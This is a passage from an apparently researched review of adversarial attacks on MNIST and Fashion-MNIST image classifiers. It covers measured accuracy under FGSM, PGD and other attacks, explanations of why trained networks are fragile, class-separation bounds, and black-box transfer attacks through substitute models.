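| VGG-16 (Rahman and Eisty) | JSMA | ℓ0 | tuned by hand | 92.67% | 73.38% |

### MNIST

Accuracy on MNIST declines more gradually. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, measured it at six budgets on a CNN with two convolutional layers, one pooling layer and a dense layer of 128 units. After two passes through the training data, the network had a clean accuracy of 98.63%. Their PGD attack took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start.

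| ε | Grey levels out of 255 | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 27.89% | 6.02% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

The network's accuracy falls by less than five points up to ε = 0.05. Most of the fall under PGD, 69 points, comes between 0.10 and 0.20. At 0.30, the network still classifies only 41 of the 10,000 images correctly.

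PGD's random start has little effect on overall accuracy. Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at ε = 0.15 with five different seeds, and accuracy stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%. Counting an image as correct only if the CNN classified it correctly in all five runs would give a lower accuracy than any single run, because different runs can fool the CNN on different images.

The attack is weaker than it could be at the largest budgets. Twenty steps of 0.01 move a pixel by at most 0.2, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range at ε = 0.1, but the range at ε = 0.3 is 0.6 wide. A stronger attack would probably lower the last two PGD figures further, although the last one is already too low to fall much.

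Hummel and colleagues also tried rounding the attacked images to 16 grey levels before classification. At ε = 0.15, this raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56%. They computed the attack without accounting for the rounding, so an attacker who knew about it might well reduce accuracy further.

Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026) give a second recent figure at ε = 0.3 in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*. They study a form of adversarial training that needs less computation, and for comparison they include an undefended network with the design that Mądry and colleagues used for MNIST in 2017, also with ε = 0.3. Averaged over three training runs, the undefended network's accuracy was 99.36% on clean images and 0.29% (standard deviation 0.07 points) under 50 steps of PGD.

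The two studies trained different networks and attacked them with different numbers of steps, but both networks classified fewer than 50 of 10,000 attacked images correctly. The network trained by Asante and colleagues had higher clean accuracy but no visible advantage under attack.

The accuracy lost on MNIST depends so heavily on the perturbation budget that a single typical figure would be misleading. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) mentions a decrease of around 60% as the usual effect of PGD on undefended image classifiers, at bounds similar to its own. On the curve of Hummel and colleagues, PGD lowers accuracy by fewer than five points at an ε of 0.05, by 60 points at about 0.14, and by 98 points at 0.30.

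Earlier experiments produced similarly extreme results, but these are not directly comparable with the PGD figures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's 2014 result was for a linear model with only two classes, and Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks on a CNN had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation.

| Network, MNIST | Attack | Norm | ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
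| Mądry design (Asante and colleagues) | PGD, 50 steps | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 99.36% | 0.29% |
| Two-layer CNN (Hummel and colleagues) | PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ | 0.3 | 98.63% | 0.41% |
| Same network | PGD, 20 steps | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 98.63% | 75.14% |
| Small CNN (Chowdhury) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.1 | 86.22% | 65.87% |
| ResNet-20 (Rahman and Eisty) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | tuned by hand | 96.56% | 58.17% |
| ResNet-20 (Rahman and Eisty) | JSMA | ℓ0 | tuned by hand | 96.56% | 59.24% |
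| VGG-16 (Rahman and Eisty) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | tuned by hand | 99.35% | 60.98% |
| VGG-16 (Rahman and Eisty) | JSMA | ℓ0 | tuned by hand | 99.35% | 59.57% |
| CNN (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) | Carlini and Wagner | ℓ2 | no limit | 99.5% | 0% of 1,000 images |
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s (Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014) | FGSM | ℓ∞ | 0.25 | 98.4% | 1% |

### How much accuracy survives a single step?

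The gap between FGSM and PGD on MNIST is widest in the middle of the ε range. At ε = 0.02 the two attacks leave almost the same accuracy, and at 0.30 even FGSM's single step usually fools the network. At 0.15, accuracy is 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD, so for at least 2,773 images an adversarial example exists within the budget but FGSM failed to find one.

When FGSM succeeds, the network can assign a high probability to the wrong class. Hummel and colleagues show a 7 that the network recognised with a probability of 0.9986. After one step at ε = 0.15, the network classified the image as a 1 with a probability of 0.71.

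Durgule measured how much the gradient changes direction during an attack on Fashion-MNIST, using the cosine similarity between gradients at successive steps. The similarity is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For the undefended network it was moderate at first and then fell, which helps explain why a single step does less damage than PGD.

In *Testing the limits*, Zarras, Kollarou and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison of attacks across the two datasets. They trained five networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and the colour-photograph dataset CIFAR-10, and ran each attack five times on every network. The network they call FCNN is fully connected, with no convolutional layers. LeNet and the "simple CNN" are small convolutional networks. MobileNetV2 and VGG11 are larger networks designed for colour photographs.

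The settings were FGSM at ε = 0.2, PGD at ε = 0.1 with 40 steps of 0.001, DeepFool with up to 100 iterations, and Carlini and Wagner's attack with 10. The paper lists the drop in accuracy, which the table below subtracts from the clean accuracy to give the accuracy under attack. The paper gives LeNet's clean accuracy on MNIST as 91%, but the same table gives an error rate of 6%, and the reported 93-point drop under DeepFool is impossible from 91%, so the table below uses 94%.

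| Network | Dataset | Clean | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN | MNIST | 92% | 24% | 59% | 1% | 81% |
| FCNN | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 33% | 63% | 11% | 55% |
| LeNet | MNIST | 94% | 83% | 93% | 1% | 88% |
| LeNet | Fashion-MNIST | 82% | 39% | 57% | 10% | 54% |
| Simple CNN | MNIST | 96% | 12% | 10% | 24% | 10% |
| Simple CNN | Fashion-MNIST | 89% | 25% | 44% | 6% | 11% |
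| MobileNetV2 | MNIST | 96% | 88% | 93% | 0% | 79% |
| MobileNetV2 | Fashion-MNIST | 84% | 19% | 9% | 30% | 9% |
| VGG11 | MNIST | 96% | 92% | 81% | 3% | 94% |
| VGG11 | Fashion-MNIST | 87% | 27% | 13% | 9% | 74% |

Several networks in this table look robust under FGSM but are weaker under PGD, whose changes to the image are smaller but better directed. VGG11 still classifies 92% of MNIST images correctly under FGSM at a budget of 0.2, which Zarras and colleagues attribute to its depth. PGD lowers the network's accuracy to 81% with half that budget, even though its 40 steps can move a pixel by only 0.04 in total. PGD also does more damage than FGSM to VGG11 and MobileNetV2 on Fashion-MNIST.

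The high accuracy figures under Carlini and Wagner's attack have a similar explanation. The attack ran for ten iterations, while Carlini and Wagner used thousands, so the search had little chance to succeed. DeepFool ran for longer and left LeNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 with 3% accuracy or less on MNIST. It has no limit on the size of the change, so its success doesn't mean that these networks would also fail within a budget of 0.2. Zarras and colleagues found DeepFool's changes easier for people to see.

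The result for Zarras and colleagues' simple CNN is not good evidence of how standard CNNs behave on MNIST, because it is hard to reconcile with other results. The network's accuracy fell to 10% under the PGD attack with steps totalling 0.04, whereas the comparable network of Hummel and colleagues still classified 93.90% of images correctly at ε = 0.05. Zarras and colleagues attribute the drop to their network's shallow architecture, but LeNet is also shallow and lost only one percentage point to the same attack. Three of the four attacks left the simple CNN with an accuracy between 10% and 12%, about what a network would score if it gave every altered image the same label. An error in preparing the images or an unusually fragile network could produce this pattern.

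### How large is the change in each norm?

The accuracy curve of Hummel and colleagues also gives an estimate of how far MNIST images lie from the nearest error, because the area under the curve equals the average size of the smallest successful change. Joining the PGD points with straight lines gives an area of 0.13, which matches the average ℓ∞ distance that Carlini and Wagner reported in 2016 with a different network and attack. The area for FGSM is 0.17 because FGSM misses many of the nearer errors.

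The same curve shows how much images differ. Subtracting each PGD accuracy from the one before it gives the share of test images that first fail in each interval:

| Smallest ε at which PGD succeeds | Share of MNIST test images |
|---|---|
| Already wrong without an attack | 1.4% |
| 0 to 0.05 | 4.7% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 18.8% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 42.7% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 26.5% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 5.6% |
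| More than 0.30 | 0.4% |

About seven in ten images are thus first misclassified at an ε between 0.10 and 0.20. The network would look nearly unaffected in a study that tests only ε = 0.05 and useless in one that tests only ε = 0.3.

The other two norms measure the overall size of the change (ℓ2) and the number of altered pixels (ℓ0). For the easiest wrong class, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack needed an average distance of 1.36, and their ℓ0 attack needed to alter 8.5 pixels on average. An ℓ2 distance of 1.36 is equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 0.049, or about 12 grey levels. Turning just two pixels from black to white gives a larger distance, √2 or about 1.41, and the ℓ0 result shows that two pixels are seldom enough to change the label. An attacker who wants a small ℓ2 distance therefore does better to make small changes to many pixels.

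The adversarial change with the smallest ℓ2 norm is not the one with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. Changing every pixel by 0.13 would give an ℓ2 distance of 3.6, more than twice the 1.36 that the ℓ2 attack needs. Clipping reduces this distance somewhat, because the black background of a digit can't become darker. A network that resisted changes of 0.13 per pixel could still be fooled by a change of ℓ2 length 1.36 that exceeded 0.13 on a few pixels, so robustness in one norm is weak evidence of robustness in another.

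In Durgule's Fashion-MNIST results, PGD fooled the network on every image at ε = 0.1, so every image is within 0.1 of an error in the ℓ∞ norm. The 8.39% of images that the network misclassified without an attack have a distance of zero, so the average distance is at most 0.092, compared with 0.13 on MNIST. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 gives an ℓ2 distance of 2.8, so every image is also within 2.8 of an error in the ℓ2 norm. The true averages are probably much smaller than these limits, because many images failed at the first step.

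### Which dataset breaks first?

Under a strong attack such as PGD, accuracy falls at a smaller ε on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. At ε = 0.1, PGD reduced accuracy to 75.14% on MNIST in the experiment by Hummel and colleagues, and to 0% on Fashion-MNIST in Durgule's. At ε = 0.2, accuracy was 6.02% on MNIST and 0% on Fashion-MNIST. Clean accuracy is about seven points lower on Fashion-MNIST, which explains only a small part of the gap at ε = 0.1.

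Durgule's attack also used larger steps than Hummel and colleagues' and three starting points instead of one. This is unlikely to explain a difference of 75 points, because Hummel and colleagues' steps could already cross the whole permitted range at ε = 0.1, and changing the random start moved their accuracy at ε = 0.15 by less than 0.2 points. The networks are similar, but Hummel and colleagues' has a dense hidden layer that Durgule's lacks.

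Zarras and colleagues remove that difference by testing the same designs on both datasets. LeNet, MobileNetV2 and VGG11 all lost far more accuracy on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, under both FGSM and PGD. For example, FGSM lowered VGG11's accuracy by 60 points on Fashion-MNIST and by 4 points on MNIST. The fully connected network and the simple CNN lost more accuracy on MNIST under both attacks.

Neither exception much weakens the evidence that Fashion-MNIST is more fragile, because the fully connected network isn't a CNN and the simple CNN's results on MNIST are doubtful. FGSM is also an unreliable way to compare the datasets' fragility at a budget as large as 0.2. If errors on Fashion-MNIST lie much closer to the original images, as Durgule's results suggest, a single step of 0.2 is more likely to overshoot them. Chowdhury's smaller FGSM step of 0.1 lowered accuracy by 27 points on Fashion-MNIST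 and 20 on MNIST. This agrees with the PGD results, but it is weak support because the MNIST network was poorly trained.

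## Why does an accurate classifier fail?

Measured distances between MNIST digits are strong evidence that the classes are far enough apart for a classifier to resist attack, so the failure comes mostly from the classifiers that ordinary training produces. Researchers agree less on why these classifiers are fragile. They may behave too much like linear functions, overfit, or rely on patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse. There is less evidence on all of these points for Fashion-MNIST.

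### Many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* attributes the failure to linearity. FGSM changes each pixel so that all the changes push a linear score in the same direction, as in the four-pixel classifier. With n pixels, weights of average magnitude m and a change of ε per pixel, the score moves by εmn.

An image in either dataset has 784 pixels. Suppose that every weight has size 0.05 and that ε = 0.1, so each pixel can move the score by 0.005:

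- With chosen signs, the contributions all point the same way and the score moves by 784 × 0.005 = 3.92.
- With random signs, most contributions cancel out and the score typically moves by √784 × 0.005 = 0.14.

The chosen change moves the score 28 times (√784) as far as a typical random change of the same size. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 is ten times larger per pixel than the attack, but it typically moves this score by only 0.05 × 28 = 1.4. This fits the result of Szegedy and colleagues, who found that about half of their digits were still classified correctly under noise of that strength.

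The sum leaves out clipping, which matters on MNIST because black pixels can't be made darker. If 600 of the 784 pixels are black and the attack would darken half of them, those 300 pixels contribute nothing and the score moves by 2.42 instead of 3.92.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that ReLU networks and similar designs, which people chose because they are easy to train, are close enough to linear for the same accumulation to occur, although they are nonlinear. The paper cites the success of FGSM as evidence, since the attack treats the loss as linear. At ε = 0.25, FGSM fooled a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several weighted sums, 89.4% of the time on MNIST. When the researchers started with an image of a 4 and steadily increased ε, the ten class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong predictions persisted over a wide range of ε.

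In a control experiment, they trained the same kind of network on images with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and FGSM still caused an error rate of 86.2%. This supports the point about random signs, since training on random changes did little to protect the network against harmful ones.

They also tested a radial basis function network, whose output shrinks with distance from a stored centre instead of growing linearly. It misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 79.3% for a linear softmax classifier. The low confidence fits the claim that linear growth produces confident mistakes, but it doesn't show that a less linear model gives the right answer.

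*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the linearity assumption more directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within any region where no unit switches on or off. The paper finds that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many such regions, and that FGSM directions cross more of them than random directions. This contradicts the assumption that the network is a single linear function around each image, though the network could still be roughly linear if each crossing changes the gradient only slightly.

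In the MNIST results of Hummel and colleagues, FGSM and PGD have nearly the same effect at ε = 0.02 but differ widely at 0.15. This suggests that the classifier is roughly linear close to the image, but not at the budgets where most digits are misclassified.

### Does a linear classifier have to be fragile?

A change of 3.92 in the score changes the predicted class only if the original score is smaller than that. A digit with 100 white pixels, all of them on weights of +0.05, has a score of 5, so the attack wouldn't change its class. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that a larger image increases the original score and the attacker's change by the same factor.

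Enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which gives 51 times as many pixels, did not make a linear SVM more fragile. The SVMs trained at each size both had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an ℓ2 change of 4.6 at the small size and 31 at the large one, which is a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

This objection doesn't affect the comparison with random noise, because the advantage of chosen signs over random ones still grows as √n. High dimension explains why noise is comparatively harmless, but not why an attacker's change can be so small compared with the differences between classes.

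Linearity alone is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin built a linear problem that has none. Each image is 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half and a right half that is all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right. Moving an image to the decision boundary turns its right half grey, and a person would also place that image halfway between the classes.

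Their alternative explanation is that real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible pixel values, and that a boundary can separate the classes perfectly within that part and still run very close to it.

Clean accuracy doesn't measure how far images are from the decision boundary, as an example with two input values shows. Suppose that the first value is −1 for one class and +1 for the other, and that the second is always 0. A linear classifier with weights (cos θ, sin θ) classifies every image correctly for any θ below 90°. At θ = 0 the boundary is at a distance of 1 from the images. At θ = 80° the distance is cos 80°, or 0.17, so the attacker needs only about a sixth of the change and makes most of it in the second value, which never varies in the clean images.

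The effect remains even if images vary slightly along the second direction. Tanay and Griffin calculate that if the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the first, tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of images.

One experiment measured tilt on real digits by comparing SVMs with a nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. The SVMs were trained on 3s and 7s with seven levels of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. With the strongest penalty, the angle between the SVM's weights and those of the nearest-centroid classifier was about 4°. With weak penalties, the angle rose to about 83°, training errors nearly disappeared and test errors increased. The boundary had tilted along directions in which the digits vary little, and the adversarial images were closer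 to the originals.

However, regularisation isn't a reliable fix. Tanay and Griffin rescaled every pixel before training, a common preparation step, and chose the penalty that gave the best accuracy. The test error fell to 1.2%, but the angle was about 86°. Rescaling had magnified rarely varying pixels near the edge of the image, and an attacker could change the predicted class using pixels outside the digit.

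All of these experiments used linear classifiers. Tanay and Griffin only hypothesise that a curved version of the same tilting affects deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) also conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance directions.

### Patterns that predict the class but break easily

A fragile pattern can still be useful, as *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows with a model in which the best possible classifier can be calculated. If tilting is a form of overfitting, however, the fragile directions should be useless on new images.

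In the model, two equally common classes have normally distributed features with means +μ and −μ. In the simplest case, the features are independent with variance 1, and the attacker may change each by up to β. The attacker can then shift each feature's mean toward zero by up to β, leaving yᵢ = μᵢ − min(μᵢ, β) for feature i. Features whose mean is smaller than β no longer help distinguish the classes. The lowest possible error rate under attack is Q(‖y‖₂), where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t.

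For example, a dataset might have one strong feature with a mean of 2 and 400 weak ones with means of 0.1. Without an attack, the best classifier weights each feature by its mean. Its average score for a member of the positive class is 2² + 400 × 0.1² = 8, with a standard deviation of √8 ≈ 2.83. An attacker with β = 0.2 can lower that score by 0.2 × (2 + 400 × 0.1) = 8.4, which puts the average on the wrong side of zero.

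| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 401 features | 99.8% | 44% |
| Strong feature only | 97.7% | 96.4% |

Training that rewards only clean accuracy favours the first classifier, because the weak features improve that accuracy. The attacker exploits these same features, whose effects add up as in the 784-pixel sum.

Bhagoji and colleagues note that Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues made a similar observation independently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). That paper's best-known experiment looks for such features in real images by relabelling them:

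1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and compute a small change that makes a standard network classify it as a cat.
2. Label the altered image "cat", although a person still sees a dog.
3. Train a new network only on images altered and relabelled in this way.
4. Test it on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new network classified many of the ordinary images correctly. Because the visible content of the training images pointed to the wrong class, the small changes must have contained patterns that also go with the new label in real photographs. The experiment used colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, so it is not direct evidence about digits or clothing. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels might leave less room for faint patterns that predict the class.

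Tanay and Griffin's SVMs provide some evidence that, on MNIST 3s and 7s, a linear classifier can become fragile both by learning useful patterns and by overfitting. As they relaxed the penalty from its strongest setting, the angle grew, and the classifier became more fragile but also more accurate on test data. Past the setting with the best test accuracy, fragility kept growing while accuracy fell.

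### Do the data leave room for a robust classifier?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether a classifier could do better under attack by measuring how far apart the classes are. For every MNIST training image, they measured the ℓ∞ distance to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest of these distances was 0.737. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.812.

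An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can move two images towards each other by 0.6 in total. Training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so no altered image can be within 0.3 of two digits from different classes. The margin is larger at ε = 0.1, the budget that Yang and colleagues list for MNIST.

A robust classifier provably exists whenever different classes are at least 2r apart and the attacker can change an image by at most r. The classifier assigns each image to the class of its nearest example. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. After a change of size r, it is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other, so the true class remains the nearest, apart from a possible tie at exactly r. MNIST training images attacked at ε = 0.3 stay within 0.3 of their true class and at least 0.437 from any other.

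The proof assumes that the classifier has access to every image that could occur. A new handwritten 3 isn't in the training set, and its distance from the known 3s can be large in the ℓ∞ norm, because a slightly shifted stroke can turn one pixel from black to white. Classifying new digits by the nearest training image in this norm may therefore work poorly. The proof shows that a robust classifier exists, but not how to learn it from 60,000 examples.

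Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measurements on sample images can't guarantee perfect accuracy on all possible ones. They argue that close pairs of images from different classes must at least be rare, since none appear between the MNIST training and test sets. They also built proof-of-concept networks that were accurate and robust on some of their datasets, which suggests neural networks can represent such classifiers.

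Bhagoji and colleagues approach the same question by calculating the smallest error rate that any classifier could achieve. If two images from different classes are no more than 2β apart, an attacker with budget β can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can be right about both. Their calculation takes 2,000 training images from each of two classes:

1. Measure the distance between every image in one class and every image in the other.
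2. Mark the pairs that are no more than 2β apart.
3. Match up as many marked pairs as possible, using each image at most once.
4. Count one unavoidable error for each matched pair.

If 200 pairs match, for example, any classifier must get at least 200 of the 4,000 images wrong, or 5%. The matching is a form of optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to move one distribution onto another. The proof also shows that some classifier achieves exactly this error rate on these images.

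Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to classes 3 and 7 of both datasets. They describe the classes as so well separated in the ℓ∞ norm that the bounds are of little interest, so they concentrated on the ℓ2 norm and compared the bounds with small CNNs trained to resist attack. The training converged up to an attack budget of 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST, but not beyond. Carlini and Wagner needed an average ℓ2 change of only 1.36 to fool a standard MNIST network, although their network distinguished ten classes instead of two.

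Even the robustly trained networks made more errors under attack than the minimum set by the bound, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Bhagoji and colleagues measured those errors with PGD, and a stronger attack could only widen the gap. The bound is less certain because it applies to 2,000 images per class, and a larger sample could contain closer pairs, which would raise it.

The two papers differ on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the best classifier changes with the attacker's budget, so some trade-off is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off isn't necessary on real image datasets because their classes are separated. The results are compatible because two normal distributions always overlap, while the MNIST digit classes that Yang and colleagues measured do not.

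At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, the failure on MNIST comes from the function that training selects. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a network with enough hidden units can represent a function that stays constant around each training image, which a linear classifier cannot do. Ordinary training does not require this, because its loss depends only on the predictions at the training images. The decision boundary can therefore pass very close to those images without increasing the loss, as long as they are on the correct side.

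### Why does Fashion-MNIST fail at smaller budgets?

Easily confused clothing classes, such as shirt and T-shirt, are an obvious possible cause of the total loss of accuracy that Durgule found at ε = 0.1. If no pixel differs by more than 0.2 between a shirt and a T-shirt, an attacker can make the two images identical by changing each pixel in both by at most 0.1.

The published distances don't show how often this happens. Yang and colleagues measured MNIST and three colour datasets, but not Fashion-MNIST. Bhagoji and colleagues did their calculation for Fashion-MNIST classes 3 and 7 (counting from 0), which are dresses and sneakers and look nothing alike. Their network separated these two with 99.9% accuracy, and robust training converged at larger ℓ2 budgets than it did for the digits 3 and 7. Some pairs of clothing classes therefore seem to be at least as well separated as digits. Bhagoji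 and colleagues report similar results for other pairs of classes but give no figures, so the bound for shirts against T-shirts is unclear.

Class overlap can't explain an accuracy of 0%. If an attacker made all T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts look identical, a classifier that labelled them all "shirt" would still be right about the shirts, and its accuracy would be 70% if the other six classes stayed separable. Durgule's network also misclassified every pair of trousers and every bag, which have no close look-alike among the ten classes.

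The two datasets' pixel values are a more plausible explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues describe MNIST as essentially binary, with each pixel recording ink or no ink. A classifier can therefore ignore moderate changes in brightness without losing information, as simple thresholding does. Near-binary pixels also help explain why the ℓ∞ distances between MNIST classes are so large, since a single pixel with ink in one image and none in the other is enough to make the distance large.

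Clothing images contain many intermediate greys, and a network needs them to tell a coat from a pullover with the same outline. Filters that respond to faint differences in texture also respond to an attacker's faint changes. All ten classes share those filters, so the sensitivity needed for shirts could make trousers and bags easier to attack too. Clipping also removes less of the attacker's change when fewer pixels are fully black. This explanation fits the results, but testing it would require measuring the same network on both datasets with their pixel values made comparable.

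### Which parts of the network carry the change?

An attack on the pixels affects the prediction through the first convolutional layer, whose output maps are called channels. Coppola and Lee (2024), in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested which channels are responsible for the errors. Their CNN had four convolutional layers and distinguished MNIST 3s from 7s with 98.92% accuracy. At ε = 0.3, Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step sizes, made the CNN misclassify every image it had classified correctly before the attack.

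For each image, Coppola and Lee computed the 16 first-layer channels twice, once from the clean image and once from the attacked one. For every possible combination of channels, they replaced the clean versions with the attacked ones, ran the rest of the network and checked whether the prediction changed. This gives stronger evidence than measuring how much each channel changes under attack, because a large change may not affect the prediction.

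Replacing a single channel had little effect on MNIST accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply only when nearly half of the channels were replaced, and replacing some combinations of seven reduced it by more than 70%. The attack on digits therefore works through many channels together, much as it works through many pixels in the linear sum. On CIFAR-10, a different network lost more than 90% of its accuracy when certain combinations of just three of its 16 channels were replaced.

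The most vulnerable channels tended to have filters with a larger ℓ2 norm. This association makes sense because larger weights amplify the filter's input, including the attacker's change. It doesn't prove that large weights cause the failure, because later layers can shrink the signal. The mixtures of clean and attacked channels are also artificial, and real images may never produce them.

*Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2022) tests whether an attack disturbs the filters that matter most for clean accuracy more than it disturbs the others. It removes the first-layer filters of a ResNet-50 one at a time and calls a filter "fragile" if the network's accuracy without it is below the average over all such removals. Fragile filters made up 37% of the layer, and under FGSM their outputs changed more on average than those of the other filters for about 89% of the test images. The results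 section gives these figures for MNIST, but the conclusion attributes them to CIFAR-10, so they are uncertain evidence about digits.

The measure also records movement in the first layer whether or not it causes an error. FGSM often fails against this architecture. A ResNet-50 trained for longer on MNIST still classified 79.4% of images correctly at ε = 0.34. The size of a filter's weights could explain both papers' findings, since a filter with large weights is likely to matter more for clean predictions and to pass on more of the attacker's change. Neither paper includes Fashion-MNIST, so it is unknown whether an attack on images of clothing spreads over many channels, as on MNIST, or needs only a few, as on CIFAR-10.

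## Do attacks computed on one model fool another?

Adversarial examples often transfer, so an image altered to fool one model also fools another. On MNIST, attackers who could only submit images and read the predicted labels made a commercial neural network misclassify 84% of altered digits at ε = 0.3. Transferred attacks usually do less damage than white-box attacks at the same ε, and their success depends heavily on the two models. For example, decision trees are easier to fool this way than convolutional networks.

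### The substitute-model attack

Training a substitute normally takes thousands of labelled images. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, avoided that cost by using the target itself to label the data. Their attack runs as follows:

1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the substitute, such as a small CNN.
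3. Submit the images to the target and record the label it gives each one.
4. Train the substitute from scratch on these labels.
5. Make a new image from each existing one and add it to the set.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times.
7. Compute adversarial examples on the substitute, for instance with FGSM, and submit them to the target.

The new images in step 5 come from the formula

x_new = x + λ · sign(∇ₓFₖ(x))

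where k is the label that the target gave to x, Fₖ is the substitute's output for that class and λ is the step size, here 0.1. The formula resembles FGSM, but its purpose is to explore directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, so that the target's labels reveal more about its decision boundary. Papernot and colleagues also tried choosing new images with random noise, and the substitutes failed to learn.

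The researchers tested the attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on a customer's data and returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST training images and received a classifier with 94.97% accuracy. They trained one substitute model starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits they drew on a laptop trackpad, so the second used no MNIST images. Both training sets doubled in each of six rounds, growing from 150 images to 9,600 and from 100 to 6,400.

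| Starting images | Labelled images after six rounds | Substitute's accuracy | Target's error rate at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 MNIST test images | 9,600 | 81.20% | 84.24% |
| 100 hand-drawn digits | 6,400 | 67.00% | 78.72% |

The target's accuracy fell from 95% to about 16% under attacks computed on one substitute, and to about 21% under attacks computed on the other, which was trained from drawn digits. A substitute can be useful without being accurate. The one trained from drawn digits was 14 points less accurate than the other, but the target's error rate under its attacks was only 5.5 points lower.

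The drawn digits also make the test more realistic. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) object that many transfer experiments let the attacker use the target's training data or know its number of classes. Drawing new digits avoids the first problem, but MetaMind's attackers still knew that there were ten classes.

The design of the substitute matters more than its accuracy. Papernot and colleagues attacked a CNN of their own at ε = 0.4, using nine substitute designs. A substitute with the same design as the target produced an error rate of 75.74%. Other designs with at least one convolutional layer produced 61% to 66%, and fully connected designs produced 43% to 54%. The drop of more than 20 points with fully connected designs is considerable, although the paper describes the effect of the design as limited.

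The target's error rate also rose with the budget, from 22.35% at ε = 0.25 to 85.22% at ε = 0.5 with the same-design substitute. The higher figure is weak evidence about robustness, because a budget of 0.5 can make a digit unreadable.

Papernot and colleagues also attacked classifiers that Amazon and Google had trained automatically on MNIST, each with about 92% accuracy. Adversarial examples computed on logistic regression substitutes trained with 800 labels produced error rates of 96.19% on Amazon's model and 88.94% on Google's, at ε = 0.3. According to Amazon's documentation, its model was also a logistic regression, which helps explain the high rate; Google did not disclose its method. With CNN substitutes and 6,400 labels, the error rates were 96.78% on Amazon's model and 97.17% on Google's.

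An attacker who pays for each query can avoid doubling the set of images every round by creating new images from only a random selection of the existing ones in later rounds. With this method and a step size that periodically changes sign, the CNN substitutes used 2,000 labels instead of 6,400 and still produced error rates of 95.68% and 91.57%.

### Which models fool which?

*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) compared five kinds of MNIST classifier: a CNN, logistic regression, a linear SVM, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images.

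They first tested transfer between models of the same kind. They split the 50,000 training images into five separate sets, trained one model of each kind on each set, and tested every model on adversarial examples computed on the other four models of its kind. Logistic regression models misclassified more than 94% of these examples, and the networks at least 49%. Transfer was weaker among SVMs, trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

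To test transfer between different kinds of model, they trained one model of each kind on all 50,000 images and used ε = 0.25 for the FGSM attacks. They also tested an ensemble in which the five models vote. The source in this table is the model on which the attacker computes the adversarial examples.

| Target | Source | Share of examples the target misclassifies |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | All sources | 47.20% to 89.29% |
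| Decision tree | Logistic regression | 87.42% |
| SVM | Logistic regression | 91.43% |
| Ensemble of the five models | Logistic regression | 44.14%, the highest rate for this target |
| CNN | All sources | 0.82% to 38.27% |

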